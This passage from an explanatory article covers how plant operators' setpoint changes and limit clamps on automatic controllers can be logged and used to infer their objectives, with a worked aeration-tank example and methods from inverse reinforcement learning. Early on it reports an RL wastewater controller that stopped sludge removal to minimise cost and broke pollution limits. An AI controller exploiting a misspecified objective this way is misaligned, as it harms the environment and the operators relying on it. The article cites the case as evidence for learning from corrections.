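# What operators' setpoint changes and limit clamps reveal about their objectives and constraints

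## What operators change and why the changes carry information

An operator correction is a change that a plant operator makes to an automatic controller while it is running. The operator may change the temperature the controller maintains, narrow its operating range, or cap one of its outputs. Operators of refineries, chemical plants and water treatment works make such changes, and the control system stores the new number whether or not anyone records a reason.

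An operator who corrects the controller prefers a different action from the one it computed. The difference may reveal what the operator wants, or a danger that the controller's designers left out. But the operator may instead have misread a display, followed a routine, or compensated for a faulty model. Machine learning has methods for inferring aims from behaviour, and most of the difficulty in applying them to a control room is distinguishing these explanations.

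Operators' changes are worth interpreting because written objectives tend to be incomplete. In *Understanding the Potential for Reinforcement Learning-Based WRRF Control Optimization*, Croll, Ikuma and colleagues (2024) trained controllers on a standard simulated wastewater plant to minimize total operating cost, which included energy, disposal of surplus sludge and a charge for pollutants in the outflow. Once a controller could also decide how much sludge to remove, it practically stopped removing any, because disposal was the largest cost, and incurred the pollution charge instead. Costs fell by 11.5%, but the outflow broke the plant's limits. Another controller, which set only oxygen levels, kept alternating between very low and very high values, a pattern that would wear out real equipment. Nobody supervised these runs, but an operator would probably have corrected both behaviors. Those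 corrections would have shown that the cost function lacked a realistic charge for pollution and left out equipment wear entirely.

### Setpoints, limits and the controllers that use them

The lowest layer of a plant's control system consists of simple feedback loops. Each loop adjusts a valve or a motor to hold a flow, temperature or pressure at a target value, called the setpoint. In many plants, a second layer above coordinates these loops. The most common form of this layer is model predictive control (MPC), which repeatedly optimizes future moves using a model of the process and explicit limits.

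*Interactive Visualization for Diagnosis of Industrial Model Predictive Controllers with Steady-State Optimizers*, by Elnawawi, Siang and colleagues, describes the usual control arrangement in refineries. An optimizer finds the most profitable steady state within the limits, then a second stage uses the process model to plan the moves that take the plant there. The calculation repeats every cycle. The controller adjusts *manipulated variables*, such as flows and the setpoints of lower-level control loops, to keep *controlled variables*, such as purities and pressures, within their limits. One controller at the Burnaby refinery in British Columbia has 64 controlled variables, which makes it hard to see at a glance why the plant behaves as it does.

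Limits matter to such a controller because the most profitable operating point lies where several of them meet. Boder, a consultant with 39 years in the field, compares MPC in *Switching off* to cruise control set at 69 mph on a motorway where the limit is 70. Human operators leave a wider margin, and Elnawawi and colleagues point out that people find it very hard to hold a plant against five or ten limits at once. A limit that the controller is pressing against is called a *binding limit*, and the plant moves when an operator changes it. Loosening any other limit, or tightening it without reaching the current operating point, has no effect until conditions change. If the operator tightens it past that point, the limit becomes binding and the controller has to move.

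The optimizer never breaks a limit on a manipulated variable, such as a flow. When it cannot satisfy every limit on the controlled variables, such as purity, it relaxes the least important ones first. Tightening a purity limit may therefore have no effect, while a tighter flow limit always holds. This may be one reason operators tighten a flow limit even when they are worried about purity, so the variable they change may not be the one that concerns them.

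Some newer controllers learn their behaviour from data. In reinforcement learning, a program receives a cost for each action and tries to find the *policy* (a rule that assigns an action to every state of the process) with the lowest total cost over time. Experimenting on a live plant is expensive and can be dangerous. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) explains that engineers can therefore train the program offline, on a fixed set of past records that show the state of the plant, the action taken, its cost and what happened next. The program has to estimate the cost of any action that the records do not contain, and because it searches for the action with the lowest cost, it tends to settle on those whose cost it has estimated too low. One remedy is to deliberately raise the estimated cost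 of unfamiliar actions.

Training can then continue on the plant itself. Bloor and colleagues report that engineers trained an acidity controller for open photobioreactors on records from a conventional feedback controller, then adjusted it daily on the real process. *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that training on the plant is useful because the real process may differ from the model, so a policy that was optimal on the model may be suboptimal on the plant.

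This history makes corrections harder to interpret. A controller that keeps adapting changes its proposals over time, so two identical corrections a month apart may respond to different proposals. The training records also already contain past operators' decisions, but not the reasons for them. RLTune, a commercial product for water utilities, starts from a year or two of plant data and then adapts on the live system. In WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization*, Martha White, a co-founder of the company that makes RLTune, explains that the product does not learn directly from what operators do when they take manual control. Their choices enter only indirectly, through the historical data, so whatever a correction could have revealed about the operator's reasons goes unused.

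### An aeration tank

This example uses an invented wastewater plant to keep the arithmetic simple enough to do by hand. Blowers push air into a tank where bacteria use the oxygen to convert ammonia. More air reduces the ammonia in the outflow but increases the electricity bill. Aeration uses a large portion of a treatment plant's energy, which is why Stewart, in *How low can you go?*, studied treatment at unusually low oxygen levels.

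The controller chooses the setpoint s for dissolved oxygen, anywhere from 0.5 to 3.0 milligrams per litre (mg/L), so as to minimize

J(s) = p·s + θ/s

The first term is the cost of energy, which rises in proportion to the oxygen level, with p = 10. The second is the risk from ammonia, which falls as oxygen rises, with θ = 14.4. Both terms are in the same arbitrary units. The best setpoint is where the slope of J, p − θ/s², equals zero, which gives s = √(θ/p) = √1.44 = 1.2 mg/L.

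The total is lowest at a setpoint of 1.2, where the two terms are 12 each and sum to 24. It rises to 33.8 at 0.5 and 34.8 at 3.0, the ends of the range. The total changes little near the minimum, so a setpoint of 1.5 gives 24.6, only 2.5% more. The best setpoint depends only on the ratio of θ to p, so doubling both would not change it.

Real tanks behave less simply than the formula for J assumes. *Data-Driven Open-Loop Simulation for Digital-Twin Operator Decision Support in Wastewater Treatment* (2026) used a simulator learned from plant data to predict the effects of raising or lowering the oxygen setpoint by 0.2. The predicted responses did not have a consistent direction, and the paper warns against treating them as a general rule of aeration. Intermittent aeration and switching between phases with and without oxygen can both change which reactions dominate. The formula ignores these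 complications, so it is useful for illustrating how an inference works but not for running a tank.

### Corrections and takeovers

Suppose an operator thinks the controller's 1.2 mg/L is too low and wants 1.5. One way to get it is a **setpoint change**, in which the operator types 1.5 over the controller's 1.2. The new value responds to the situation at that moment, and the controller will propose 1.2 again at its next calculation unless the system holds the operator's entry. Staff using advisory systems make very similar changes. Johnson, Yang and colleagues, in *Full-Scale Development and Piloting of a Hybrid Digital Twin*, describe a program on trial at four wastewater plants that only recommends settings, including oxygen setpoints at one plant. When staff reject a recommendation and enter their own value, both values are available to compare.

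The operator could instead impose a **tightened limit** by raising the lower limit from 0.5 to 1.5. The controller would then settle at 1.5, because J rises steadily on either side of its minimum and 1.5 is the permitted value nearest to 1.2. The controller could still move higher. A **clamped output** restricts the controller more, by capping or fixing a variable it would otherwise move. For example, an operator who sets both the lower and upper limits to 1.5 has fixed the oxygen setpoint.

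On the day of the change a trend chart would show the same flat line at 1.5 in every case. The corrections come apart when something else moves, for instance the price of electricity:

| Energy price p | No correction | Lower limit raised to 1.5 | Both limits set to 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 mg/L | 1.5 mg/L | 1.5 mg/L |
| 3.6 (cheap power) | 2.0 mg/L | 2.0 mg/L | 1.5 mg/L |
| 22.5 (expensive power) | 0.8 mg/L | 1.5 mg/L | 1.5 mg/L |

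Raising the lower limit rules out only low oxygen and leaves the rest to the controller, whereas fixing the value also rules out 2.0. Worry about low oxygen is no reason to forbid 2.0, so an operator who fixes the value either is worried about something else or has restricted the controller more than that worry requires.

A takeover differs from all of these because the operator switches the controller off and runs the process by hand. Elnawawi and colleagues write that plants deliberately give operators this freedom, for safety. How the operator then runs the plant is also evidence. But unless the controller keeps calculating in the background, there is no proposed action to compare with the operator's, and an objection to how it handles one variable looks like a rejection of the whole controller. Boder observes that when a problem arises in a large controller, operators tend to switch it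 off entirely and do not always isolate the part at fault.

Plants differ in how much they let operators correct the controller. Most, in Boder's experience, let operators change limits freely, but a few lock many of the limits and leave little more than the on/off switch. Mark Darby, a consultant interviewed by McMillan and Weiner in *Model Predictive Control*, had seen a tendency towards fewer adjustable limits. The argument for locking is that limits set too narrowly can hide a badly performing controller, whereas a controller that operators have switched off forces somebody to repair it. That is a reasonable argument about maintenance, but locking also makes operators' corrections less informative, because it leaves them one very coarse way to object, which is to switch the controller off.

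### A refinery that clamped itself to a standstill

The best example of the cumulative effect of corrections comes from a catalytic cracker, the refinery unit that breaks heavy oil into lighter products. Boder was asked to examine a large optimization scheme there, in which one optimizer coordinated separate controllers for the reactor, the regenerator and a string of distillation columns. Somebody had switched the optimizer off, and it had stayed off for quite a while.

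Boder found that in nearly all the controllers, operators had gradually clamped most of the low and high limits on flows, temperatures and pressures. They had done the same to many of the controlled variables, which in such a scheme can include product analyses, valve positions and the pressure differences that warn of flooding in a column. This left the optimizer with nothing to optimize. Boder calls such clamping the most common problem he has seen with multivariable controllers, and he has also seen it in petrochemical plants.

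Elnawawi and colleagues explain that, at the optimizer's solution, the number of manipulated variables still free to move equals the number of controlled variables held at their limits. Each mistaken clamp can therefore take away one degree of freedom, leaving the controller fewer variables with which to reach its targets. It may then do things that nobody wants, such as cutting the feed rate. An operator who does not connect this with a clamp from last month sees an unreliable controller and thinks another clamp is sensible. Boder does not report this spiral at his refinery, though he does remark that operators sometimes cause the trouble themselves without realizing it.

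Boder tends to attribute clamping to bad habits, calling it a temptation that good training and discipline help operators resist. Perry (2019), a control engineer at Chevron Phillips Chemical, argues in *For Robust, Maintainable Advanced Control, Keep It Simple* that when operators clamp manipulated variables to prevent poor control action, the usual cause is a fault in the controller's design or a poor or missing part of its process model. On Perry's view, such a clamp is more likely to indicate a problem with the controller than with the operator's training. Both write from long experience but neither gives counts, so the disagreement remains unresolved, though each is probably right about some plants.

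Clamps can also stay in place after the reason for them has passed. Elnawawi and colleagues cite earlier work on limits that operators tighten because of a faulty instrument or some local condition. The condition may last for days or weeks, and by the time it has passed, people may have forgotten the clamp. In *Steady-State Optimality Analysis of MPC Controllers*, Vargan, Puk and colleagues (2024) distinguish a refinery's documented limits from the limits its operators set, usually to ride out a disturbance, and do not always change back. A clamp in force is therefore weak evidence of what anyone currently wants.

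### Rival reasons for the same correction

Boder's article mainly lists reasons why operators switch advanced controllers off. Most of these reasons could also lead an operator to move a setpoint or a limit, so they are a good starting list of rival explanations for those changes. Boder does not test the predictions in the table, which are inferences from these reasons.

| Reason for the correction | How it arises | What it would predict |
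|---|---|---|
| Missing constraint | The operator watches a limit that the controller's designers left out | Corrections cluster where one variable nears the same value, whoever is on shift |
| Changed objective | Prices, products or priorities have moved since commissioning | From some date on, corrections lean one way across many conditions |
| Wrong process model | The process has drifted, or the model lacks a relationship | Corrections come where predictions miss the measurements, and stop once engineers repair the model |
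| Passing disturbance | An upset, a shutdown or an unusual load | The correction starts with the event and ends with it, unless somebody forgets it |
| Mistrust | The controller has behaved erratically, or its moves make no sense to the operator | Many limits tighten at once after a bad episode, including limits with no bearing on it |
| Poor training | An operator missed the training or is new to the panel | Corrections differ by person or shift and fade after training |
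| Preference for manual work | Some people would rather drive than use cruise control | The same few operators intervene even when the process is calm and the controller does well |

Only a missing constraint or a changed objective concerns what the plant should be doing. A correction made because the model is wrong reflects a disagreement about facts. An operator may have exactly the same objective as the controller and still correct it, knowing that the tank responds more slowly than the model predicts. The last three reasons mostly concern the operator's relationship with the machine, and it would be a mistake to build them into the controller's objective.

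A temporary disturbance is harder to classify. Ganesh Rao, RLCore's chief executive, gives WaterWorld the example of a football game. The operator knows that the game is on and that the load will rise, but the software lacks this information. An operator who raises the oxygen setpoint an hour before half-time is acting on a better forecast, but someone reading the log without knowing about the game could easily conclude that the operator is unusually averse to ammonia.

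An operator may also have several reasons for the same change. If a missing constraint goes unrepaired for a year, operators come to mistrust the controller, and their later clamps will reflect both the missing constraint and the mistrust. Darby, in the interview with McMillan and Weiner, wants limits to be consistent across all shifts, and where they are not, training or temperament becomes the more likely explanation. Habit, meaning a correction triggered by time, place or routine regardless of what the process is doing, can resemble almost any row of the table and needs separate tests.

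### Inferring an objective, inferring a constraint

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from behaviour and looks for an objective that would explain it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a cost and looks for good behaviour. If an operator repeatedly pays for extra air when a little less would do, the inferred objective will give ammonia a large weight. Bloor and colleagues mention one use in process engineering, in which researchers inferred an operating policy for a crystallization process from an expert that was itself a controller, a nonlinear MPC. Such a controller is easy to learn from because it consistently optimizes an explicit objective at every step, so the result is little evidence that IRL would work on human operators.

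Constraint inference tries to identify forbidden regions instead of weights. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines it as inferring the implicit constraints that experts adhere to from demonstrations of their behavior. Its running example is a program that must find the shortest path across a grid from a start to a goal. The program first plans the direct route. The expert did not go that way, so the program marks the stretch the expert avoided as forbidden and plans again, repeating this until its path matches the expert's. The method assumes that when a competent person passes over an option that looks better, something was probably wrong with that option. If the expert took the detour for some other reason, the program will have marked an allowed stretch as forbidden.

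Operators sometimes state a constraint outright, so nobody has to infer it. At one of the plants that Johnson and colleagues describe, the optimizer was to smooth the nitrogen load by filling and draining a storage tank. The staff required that the tank be emptied once a day, and the engineers added this as a constraint. If the staff had not mentioned it, the engineers would have seen only operators draining a tank for no apparent gain, and would have had to infer the rule from that.

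Most of these methods expect full demonstrations, which show a whole course of action. A correction shows only the number that the controller proposed and the number that somebody changed it to. Liu and colleagues note a growing body of research on learning from human interventions, which suits settings where people cannot easily run the whole system themselves.

They also state that different combinations of objective and constraint can explain the same behaviour. An operator who moves the tank's setpoint from 1.2 to 1.5 may put a higher weight on ammonia than 14.4, or may agree with J exactly but refuse to let oxygen fall below 1.5 for a reason that J does not contain. Constraint-inference methods usually avoid this ambiguity by assuming that the objective is known and solving only for the constraints. In a plant, the controller's objective is known because an engineer wrote it down, but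 the correction raises the question of whether the operator shares it.

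## Recording corrections so that they can be interpreted

Most plants already store their operators' changes. *Workflow mining of operator audit trails*, by Schmidt, Gärtler and colleagues, describes the usual arrangement, in which a central database called the historian keeps measurements, alarms and a list of every setpoint change and valve movement. The medium-sized power plant studied in the paper generates about 80 million events a year. Plants seldom do more with the list of operator changes than store it. The list shows what somebody changed and when, but it often lacks several things an analyst needs to work out why.

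### What the record should contain

The old and new values are the easiest part of a correction to record. The OPC Foundation's *6.4.25 AuditWriteUpdateEventType*, part of a standard for exchanging data between industrial systems, requires both in the entry that records a changed value. Unified Automation's *NET Based OPC UA Client/Server SDK*, a toolkit for the same standard, also has fields for the user's identity and the time the user started the action.

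The exact values of setpoint changes are worth recording. Van der Hoorn (2023), in *Identifying procedural automation opportunities in the process industry using pattern mining*, searched more than three years of logs from Shell's Rotterdam site for operators' usual responses to alarms, and reduced every setpoint change to "increase" or "decrease". That is enough for finding routines to automate, but without the size of the correction, we can't tell how much the operator was willing to sacrifice for it.

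Recording only the direction of a correction can also mislead. When a vibration alarm sounded on one of the fans at Rotterdam, operators usually slowed the fan down, as the plant's documentation advises, but sometimes they sped it up. Staff told van der Hoorn that both were valid, because the fan resonates at a particular load and moving away from that load in either direction stops the vibration. Someone who averaged these corrections might conclude that operators had no consistent aim, but if the record includes the load and the vibration, it is obvious that they were trying to stop the vibration.

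The record should show the process state as the operator saw it. Engineers may later recalibrate a sensor, and new forecasts often overwrite old ones. If the ammonia analyser read 4 mg/L when the true value was 2, an operator who raised the oxygen setpoint was responding to 4, and an analyst working from the recalibrated data would think the operator unusually cautious. Schmidt and colleagues look for the causes of an intervention by comparing signals just before it with their long-term averages. At their plant they checked only signals that were part of the intervention, which could miss an ammonia reading that led an operator to change an oxygen setpoint.

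An active alarm may have prompted the change, and the number of alarms suggests how busy the operator was. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) lists alarm counts and response times among the data that could help explain operators' workload and errors. An operator cited in *Human-system Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (2026), a guide for a particle accelerator's control room, said that operators make many judgement calls when adjusting the machine and are pickier when little else is going on. The record therefore needs to identify the shift and the operator, if only by a consistent code.

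The record also needs to show when someone reversed the change. A setpoint of 16 that becomes 1.6 four seconds later was a typing error, while a change that lasts exactly as long as a storm was probably a response to it.

If an operator gives a reason for a change, it is usually recorded separately from the change itself. In *Extraction and Graphical Representation of Operator Responses to Multivariate Alarms*, Hu, Al-Dabbagh and colleagues distinguish actions that control systems can easily log, such as adjusting a setpoint, from those they usually cannot, such as talking to a colleague, checking a manual or thinking about the cause. The accelerator operators keep their shift notes in an electronic logbook separate from the control system, so an analyst would have to match notes to changes by time. It is best to keep the operator's own words and the time they were written, since a reason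 written at the end of a shift may be partly reconstructed.

### Why the proposed action is essential

Suppose the log shows that an operator moved the aeration tank's oxygen setpoint from 1.2 to 1.6 mg/L. If the controller was still proposing 1.2, the operator overrode it and accepted a cost of 25 instead of 24 under the controller's formula. But if the energy price p had just fallen from 10 to 5.625, the best setpoint became √(14.4/5.625) = 1.6, and the operator only entered the value the controller was about to set. The log entry is the same in both cases, although the operator disagreed with the controller only in the first.

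The old value is therefore a poor substitute for the proposal, because it is what the controller chose last time rather than what it would have chosen next. Relying on the old value can also hide a correction. If the energy price jumps to 22.5, the controller proposes 0.8. An operator who then holds the setpoint at 1.2 has made a correction of 0.4, even though the old and new values are identical.

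Some systems store the proposal directly. The log in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), a control-room study, contains the setting an AI system suggested, the setting the human chose and the difference between them. The refinery controllers that Elnawawi and colleagues describe produce a measurement, an optimizer's target, and upper and lower limits for each variable at every cycle. The target can serve as the proposed action only if it comes from before the correction. Once an operator has raised the tank's lower limit to 1.6, the optimizer's target is also 1.6, so comparing the two shows no disagreement.

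Plants that store proposals should do so at every cycle, because periods without corrections are also evidence.

### Replaying the controller

If nobody stored the proposal, an analyst can often recover it by replay. The analyst loads the version of the controller that was in force, undoes the operator's change, feeds in the measurements, prices and forecasts from that moment, and runs the calculation once. The version includes the process model, the cost function and all the other limits, including any that operators had changed earlier.

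Vargan and colleagues did something close to this for the refinery unit whose limits they examined. They built a copy of the controller's steady-state calculation and solved it for each hour of a 48-hour period, first with the operators' limits and then with those limits returned, one at a time, to their documented values. Each hour took about seven seconds to process. The copy leaves out the dynamics, so it shows where the controller would have settled but not what move it would have made next.

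Replay is most reliable for the first calculation after a correction. An hour later, the extra air has already removed some ammonia, so the replayed controller starts from a tank state that it would not have produced by itself. Replay can still show what the controller would propose for that state, but finding out how the tank would have behaved without the correction also requires a simulator of the tank.

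Replay fails when any of its inputs is missing. Engineers may have replaced the process model without keeping the old one. To replay a controller that keeps learning, such as the photobioreactor controller that engineers adjusted every day, the analyst needs a saved copy for each day. If the controller tries random actions in order to learn, the analyst also needs the random numbers. Many controllers also carry an estimate of unmeasured disturbances from one calculation to the next, and a replay without that estimate starts from the wrong state. The stored data may also be too coarse, as with thermostat logs whose five-minute averaging produced setpoints nobody had entered.

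A sensible check is to replay periods in which nobody intervened and compare the results with the setpoints the controller chose. If they differ by up to 0.1 mg/L, the replay cannot be used to distinguish a correction of 0.1 mg/L from no correction. When the error is larger than the corrections of interest, leaving the proposal blank is better than filling in the old value.

### Grouping changes into episodes

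An operator who wants a setpoint of 1.6 may press a "raise" key four times, so the log will also contain 1.3, 1.4 and 1.5, which the operator never wanted. All four entries belong to one *episode*, a group of changes that follow from a single decision. Some software can merge such entries. For example, *IoT Miner* (2025), a tool that turns sensor data into event logs, has an option to merge consecutive identical activities. For a setpoint, the merged entry should keep the first old value and the last new one.

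Failing to group the entries can exaggerate the evidence. Suppose one correction triples the odds that the operator gives ammonia a higher weight than the controller does. Four independent corrections would multiply the odds by 3⁴ = 81, but four presses of the same key to make one correction should multiply them by only 3.

*Towards Operator 4.0, Increasing Production Efficiency and Reducing Operator Workload* (Dörgő, Varga and colleagues, 2018) provides some evidence of how often operators' changes come in groups. The team analysed about four months of logs from a delayed coker, a unit that breaks down very heavy oil, at the Danube refinery in Hungary. The logs covered more than 2,000 tags, which are labels for individual process variables. Earlier research had put operators' reaction time at roughly 20 seconds, so the team assumed that actions within ten seconds of each other were responses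 to the same stimulus. This gave them almost 10,000 series of actions.

Dörgő and colleagues then counted which actions occurred in the same series, ignoring the order because operators may carry out the same steps in different orders. One tag appeared in 17.06% of the series, and both it and a second tag appeared in 9.21%. Operators who acted on the first tag therefore also acted on the second more than half the time, so treating the two as separate evidence would often count one decision twice. Among the recurring patterns around this pair, nine connected operator actions with each other and only two connected them with alarms, so alarms alone would probably not explain why operators made these changes. The refinery had masked the tag names, so outsiders cannot tell what the pair was for.

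The right time window is partly a matter of judgement. Bántay (2025), in *Frequent pattern and process mining-based process operation analysis*, suggests starting a new series after a gap of 10 to 60 seconds. Schmidt and colleagues give the user a slider and say they are still working out the best length. Any window of this kind groups keystrokes well enough, but an aeration tank responds slowly, so an operator may raise the setpoint to 1.4, wait half an hour to see what the ammonia does, then raise it to 1.6. The second change depends on the first and on what happened in between. Linking the two changes while keeping both values preserves this information for methods that learn from sequences of corrections.

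Overlapping windows cause another kind of double counting. When Bántay matches operator actions to groups of alarms, one action can belong to two groups. Van der Hoorn avoids this by ending each window when the same alarm next sounds, so each action counts only once for that alarm.

### Whose change it was, and whether anyone still wants it

These logs mix operators' actions with entries from other sources. The laboratory plant in *Batch Distillation Data for Developing Machine Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* (2025) writes changed actuator settings, breaches of safety thresholds and the steps of programmed recipes to a single log file. Bántay's log from an alkylation plant, which makes a petrol component, recorded more than 200,000 events of ten types over four months. About 80,000 of them were alarms, alarm clearances or operator actions.

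Filtering by type should remove most entries made by recipes and by interlocks, which automatically stop equipment when something is unsafe. It may not remove engineers' changes, which can look just like operators' changes. If an engineer narrows a limit to follow a pump test plan, the new limit is little evidence of how operators want to run the pump. The user account usually distinguishes engineers' changes from operators', unless the engineer was working at a panel where an operator had already logged in.

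A limit appears in every reading while it is in force, which can make one decision look like many. In the refinery data, Vargan and colleagues found that an operator had changed one limit and restored it 12 hours later. Hourly data contain 12 readings of the changed limit, but the operator made only two decisions. Two other operator limits were also costing the refinery money, and Vargan and colleagues recommend investigating them more closely. Because operators sometimes forget to restore a limit, a useful record includes when the limit was set, last confirmed (in a handover note, for example) and restored, and when it was binding.

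### One evening at the aeration tank

The following log is invented. The controller recalculates every five minutes, and the energy price is 10 until 22:00, when it falls to 3.6.

| Time | Source | Entry | Old | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18:52:10 | Alarm system | High ammonia alarm | Off | On |
| 18:58:31 | Operator B | Oxygen setpoint | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 18:58:33 | Operator B | Oxygen setpoint | 1.3 | 1.4 |
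| 18:58:35 | Operator B | Oxygen setpoint | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 18:58:37 | Operator B | Oxygen setpoint | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 18:58:41 | Interlock | Mixer 2 | Running | Stopped |
| 18:58:52 | Operator B | Oxygen lower limit | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| 19:45:30 | Alarm system | High ammonia alarm | On | Off |
| 22:00:00 | Controller | Oxygen setpoint | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 22:40:12 | Operator C | Oxygen lower limit | 1.6 | 0.5 |

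The interlock's entry falls in the middle of operator B's changes, so grouping by time alone would include it, but the source column shows that it came from elsewhere. The limit change came 15 seconds after the last keystroke, so a ten-second window would make it a separate series. It clearly belongs with the others, because the controller would have overwritten the setpoint at 19:00, and raising the lower limit to the same value was a way to keep the setpoint at 1.6 after that.

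To recover the proposal, the analyst puts the lower limit back to 0.5 and replays the 19:00 calculation, which gives 1.2. The ammonia reading comes from the historian and the reason from the shift log:

| Field | Finished record |
|---|---|
| Correction | Oxygen setpoint from 1.2 to 1.6 mg/L, held by raising the lower limit from 0.5 to 1.6 |
| Proposed action | 1.2 mg/L, from replay of the 19:00 calculation |
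| State on screen | Ammonia 4.1 mg/L and rising, no rain forecast |
| Active alarms | High ammonia, from 18:52 to 19:45 |
| Who | Operator B, evening shift |
| Stated reason | "More air until ammonia settles", written at 19:20 |
| Limit binding | 18:58 to 22:00 |
| Reversed | 22:40, by operator C on the night shift |
| Counts as | One correction |

The ammonia alarm cleared at 19:45, but the limit held the setpoint at 1.6 for more than two hours afterwards. Operator B may have wanted a safety margin or may have forgotten about the limit, so those two hours are much weaker evidence than the original change. At 22:00 cheaper power raised the controller's computed setpoint to 2.0, and the limit stopped having any effect. Operator C's change at 22:40 therefore did not move the setpoint. It looks like tidying up at the start of a shift and is not evidence that C thought 1.6 had been too high.

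## Estimating a preference from a setpoint change

In the invented aeration tank example, the controller proposed 1.2 mg/L one evening and operator B entered 1.6. Suppose B chose 1.6 out of preference, balancing energy against ammonia as the controller does. The controller minimizes J(s) = p·s + θ/s, with p = 10 and θ = 14.4, so its best setpoint is √(θ/p) = 1.2. What value of θ would make 1.6 the best setpoint?

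If 1.6 is exactly the setpoint B considers best, then √(θ/10) = 1.6 and θ = 25.6. But B may only have thought that 1.6 was better than 1.2, in which case

10·1.6 + θ/1.6 < 10·1.2 + θ/1.2

and θ can be anything above 19.2. B's ideal setpoint is then somewhere above 1.39. It could be 1.5, in which case B went slightly too far, or 2.0, in which case B stopped early. Stopping early would be quite reasonable, because an operator whose ideal is 2.0 (θ = 40) gets 81% of the available improvement just by moving from 1.2 to 1.6.

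The choice between these readings matters because a learned weight also affects what the controller does under other conditions. With θ = 25.6, the controller would choose 2.67 mg/L if the energy price fell to 3.6 and 1.07 mg/L if it rose to 22.5, although B has expressed no view on either setpoint.

### A model of imperfect corrections

Most methods for this problem come from robotics. Robot arms that work near people usually treat a push as a disturbance, giving way and then returning to their plan when the person lets go. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues argue in *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021) that people often push on purpose because the robot is doing the task wrongly, so a push is evidence about what the robot should optimize. In their running example, a robot carries a cup of coffee too high above a table and someone pushes its arm down.

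They assume that the person judges a path by a weighted sum of features, such as the cup's height, and also dislikes effort. The person chooses corrections according to a Boltzmann model, in which better options are exponentially more likely but mistakes occur. Their formulas maximize a reward. With the signs reversed, so that lower is better as in the tank, the model is

P(ξₕ) ∝ exp(−w·Φ(ξₕ) − λ‖ξₕ − ξᵣ‖²)

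where ξᵣ is the path the robot planned and ξₕ is the path the person wants instead. Φ lists how much of each feature a path contains and w lists the weights, so w·Φ is the path's cost. The last term is the effort, which grows with the square of the distance between the two paths. The robot does not observe ξₕ directly, so it estimates it by bending its planned path smoothly in the direction of the push.

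For the tank, the "paths" are the setpoints 1.2 and 1.6, the features are s and 1/s, and the weights are p and θ. If B's θ really is 25.6 and we ignore effort, the cost is 32.00 at 1.6, 32.07 at 1.5 and 32.06 at 1.7. The model then predicts that B would enter 1.5 and 1.7 each about 94% as often as 1.6, and would leave the setpoint at 1.2 about 26% as often. A single entry is therefore fairly good evidence that B wants more oxygen than the controller does, but it barely distinguishes an ideal of 1.5 from one of 1.7.

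### From one correction to new weights

To turn the model into a proper probability, the robot has to divide by a sum over every correction the person could have made. That sum depends on w and takes too long to compute while someone is holding the arm. Losey and colleagues approximate it using the robot's own plan, which gives

P(ξₕ | w) ≈ exp(w·[Φ(ξᵣ) − Φ(ξₕ)] − λ‖ξₕ − ξᵣ‖²)

Weights now fit the correction well if the corrected path scores much better under them than the planned one. This follows the weaker of the two readings of B's change, that the correction improves on the plan but may not be optimal.

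The approximation has a side effect. The logarithm of this probability is a straight line in w, so a larger θ always fits B's correction better, without limit. The exact sum would have prevented this, since an operator with an enormous θ should have gone far beyond 1.6. Losey and colleagues instead add a prior, a bell curve centred on the robot's initial weights w₀ with variance η. After one correction, the best estimate maximizes

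w·[Φ(ξᵣ) − Φ(ξₕ)] − ‖w − w₀‖²/(2η)

The effort term has dropped out because it does not contain w. Setting the derivative to zero gives the *feature-difference update*:

w = w₀ − η·[Φ(ξₕ) − Φ(ξᵣ)]

The robot lowers the weight of any feature the correction increases and raises the weight of any feature it reduces. Pushing the cup down reduces its height, so the robot penalizes height more and keeps the cup low for the rest of the task. After each later correction, the robot applies the same rule to its latest weights.

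Engineers usually call η the step size and choose it by trial and error. In this derivation it is the variance of the prior, so it represents how far the person's weights are likely to be from the robot's before any correction.

### Three step sizes at the tank

Moving from 1.2 to 1.6 raises s by 0.4 and lowers 1/s by 0.208. The update therefore lowers p by 0.4η and raises θ by 0.208η.

| Step size η | New p | New θ | New best setpoint | Best setpoint if p stays at 10 |
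|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.0 | 15.4 | 1.39 mg/L | 1.24 mg/L |
| 10 | 6.0 | 16.5 | 1.66 mg/L | 1.28 mg/L |
| 20 | 2.0 | 18.6 | 3.05 mg/L | 1.36 mg/L |

After a single correction, the estimated preference can depend more on the step size than on the evidence. All three rows use the same correction, but the smallest step barely makes 1.6 score better than 1.2, while the largest puts the setpoint above the controller's permitted range. At η = 25, the energy weight would reach zero and the controller would use as much air as it could get.

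Most of the change comes from the falling energy weight. If the analyst holds p at 10 because the bill gives the electricity price, none of the three steps raises θ to 19.2, so the updated formula would still rank 1.2 above 1.6, even though B has just shown the opposite preference.

Further corrections can reduce the error left by a small step but may increase the error left by a large one. With η = 5 and both weights free, the controller next proposes 1.39. If B enters 1.6 again each time, the following proposals are 1.51 and 1.57. With η = 20, the controller goes to its upper limit of 3.0, B lowers it to 1.6, and the next proposal is 0.65.

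### Why only the ratio can be learned

The best setpoint is √(θ/p), so B's choice of 1.6 can at most show that θ/p = 2.56. An operator with p = 10 and θ = 25.6 has this ratio, as does one with p = 5.625 and θ = 14.4. The first worries more about ammonia than the controller does, and the second worries less about the electricity bill, but both would always choose the same setpoint. The weaker reading also limits only the ratio, showing that θ/p is above 1.92.

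In the Boltzmann model, increasing all the weights by the same factor describes an operator who has the same priorities but acts on them more consistently. If both of B's weights doubled, B's ideal would still be 1.6, but the model would predict that B leaves the setpoint at 1.2 only 7% as often as B enters 1.6, instead of 26%.

It therefore makes sense to fix one weight and express the others relative to it. Krupa, El Hasnaouy and colleagues (2025) could also rescale the weights they learned for a predictive controller, and they limited this freedom by requiring one weight to be at least 1 (*Learning the MPC objective function from human preferences*). For the tank, p is the natural weight to fix, because the plant's electricity price is known.

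The effect of a given step size also depends on the scale of the weights. If the engineers had written the same objective with p = 20 and θ = 28.8, the controller would behave identically, but a step of 10 would move its best setpoint to only 1.39 instead of 1.66. A step size copied from another controller is therefore of little use unless the weights are on the same scale.

### Coactive learning

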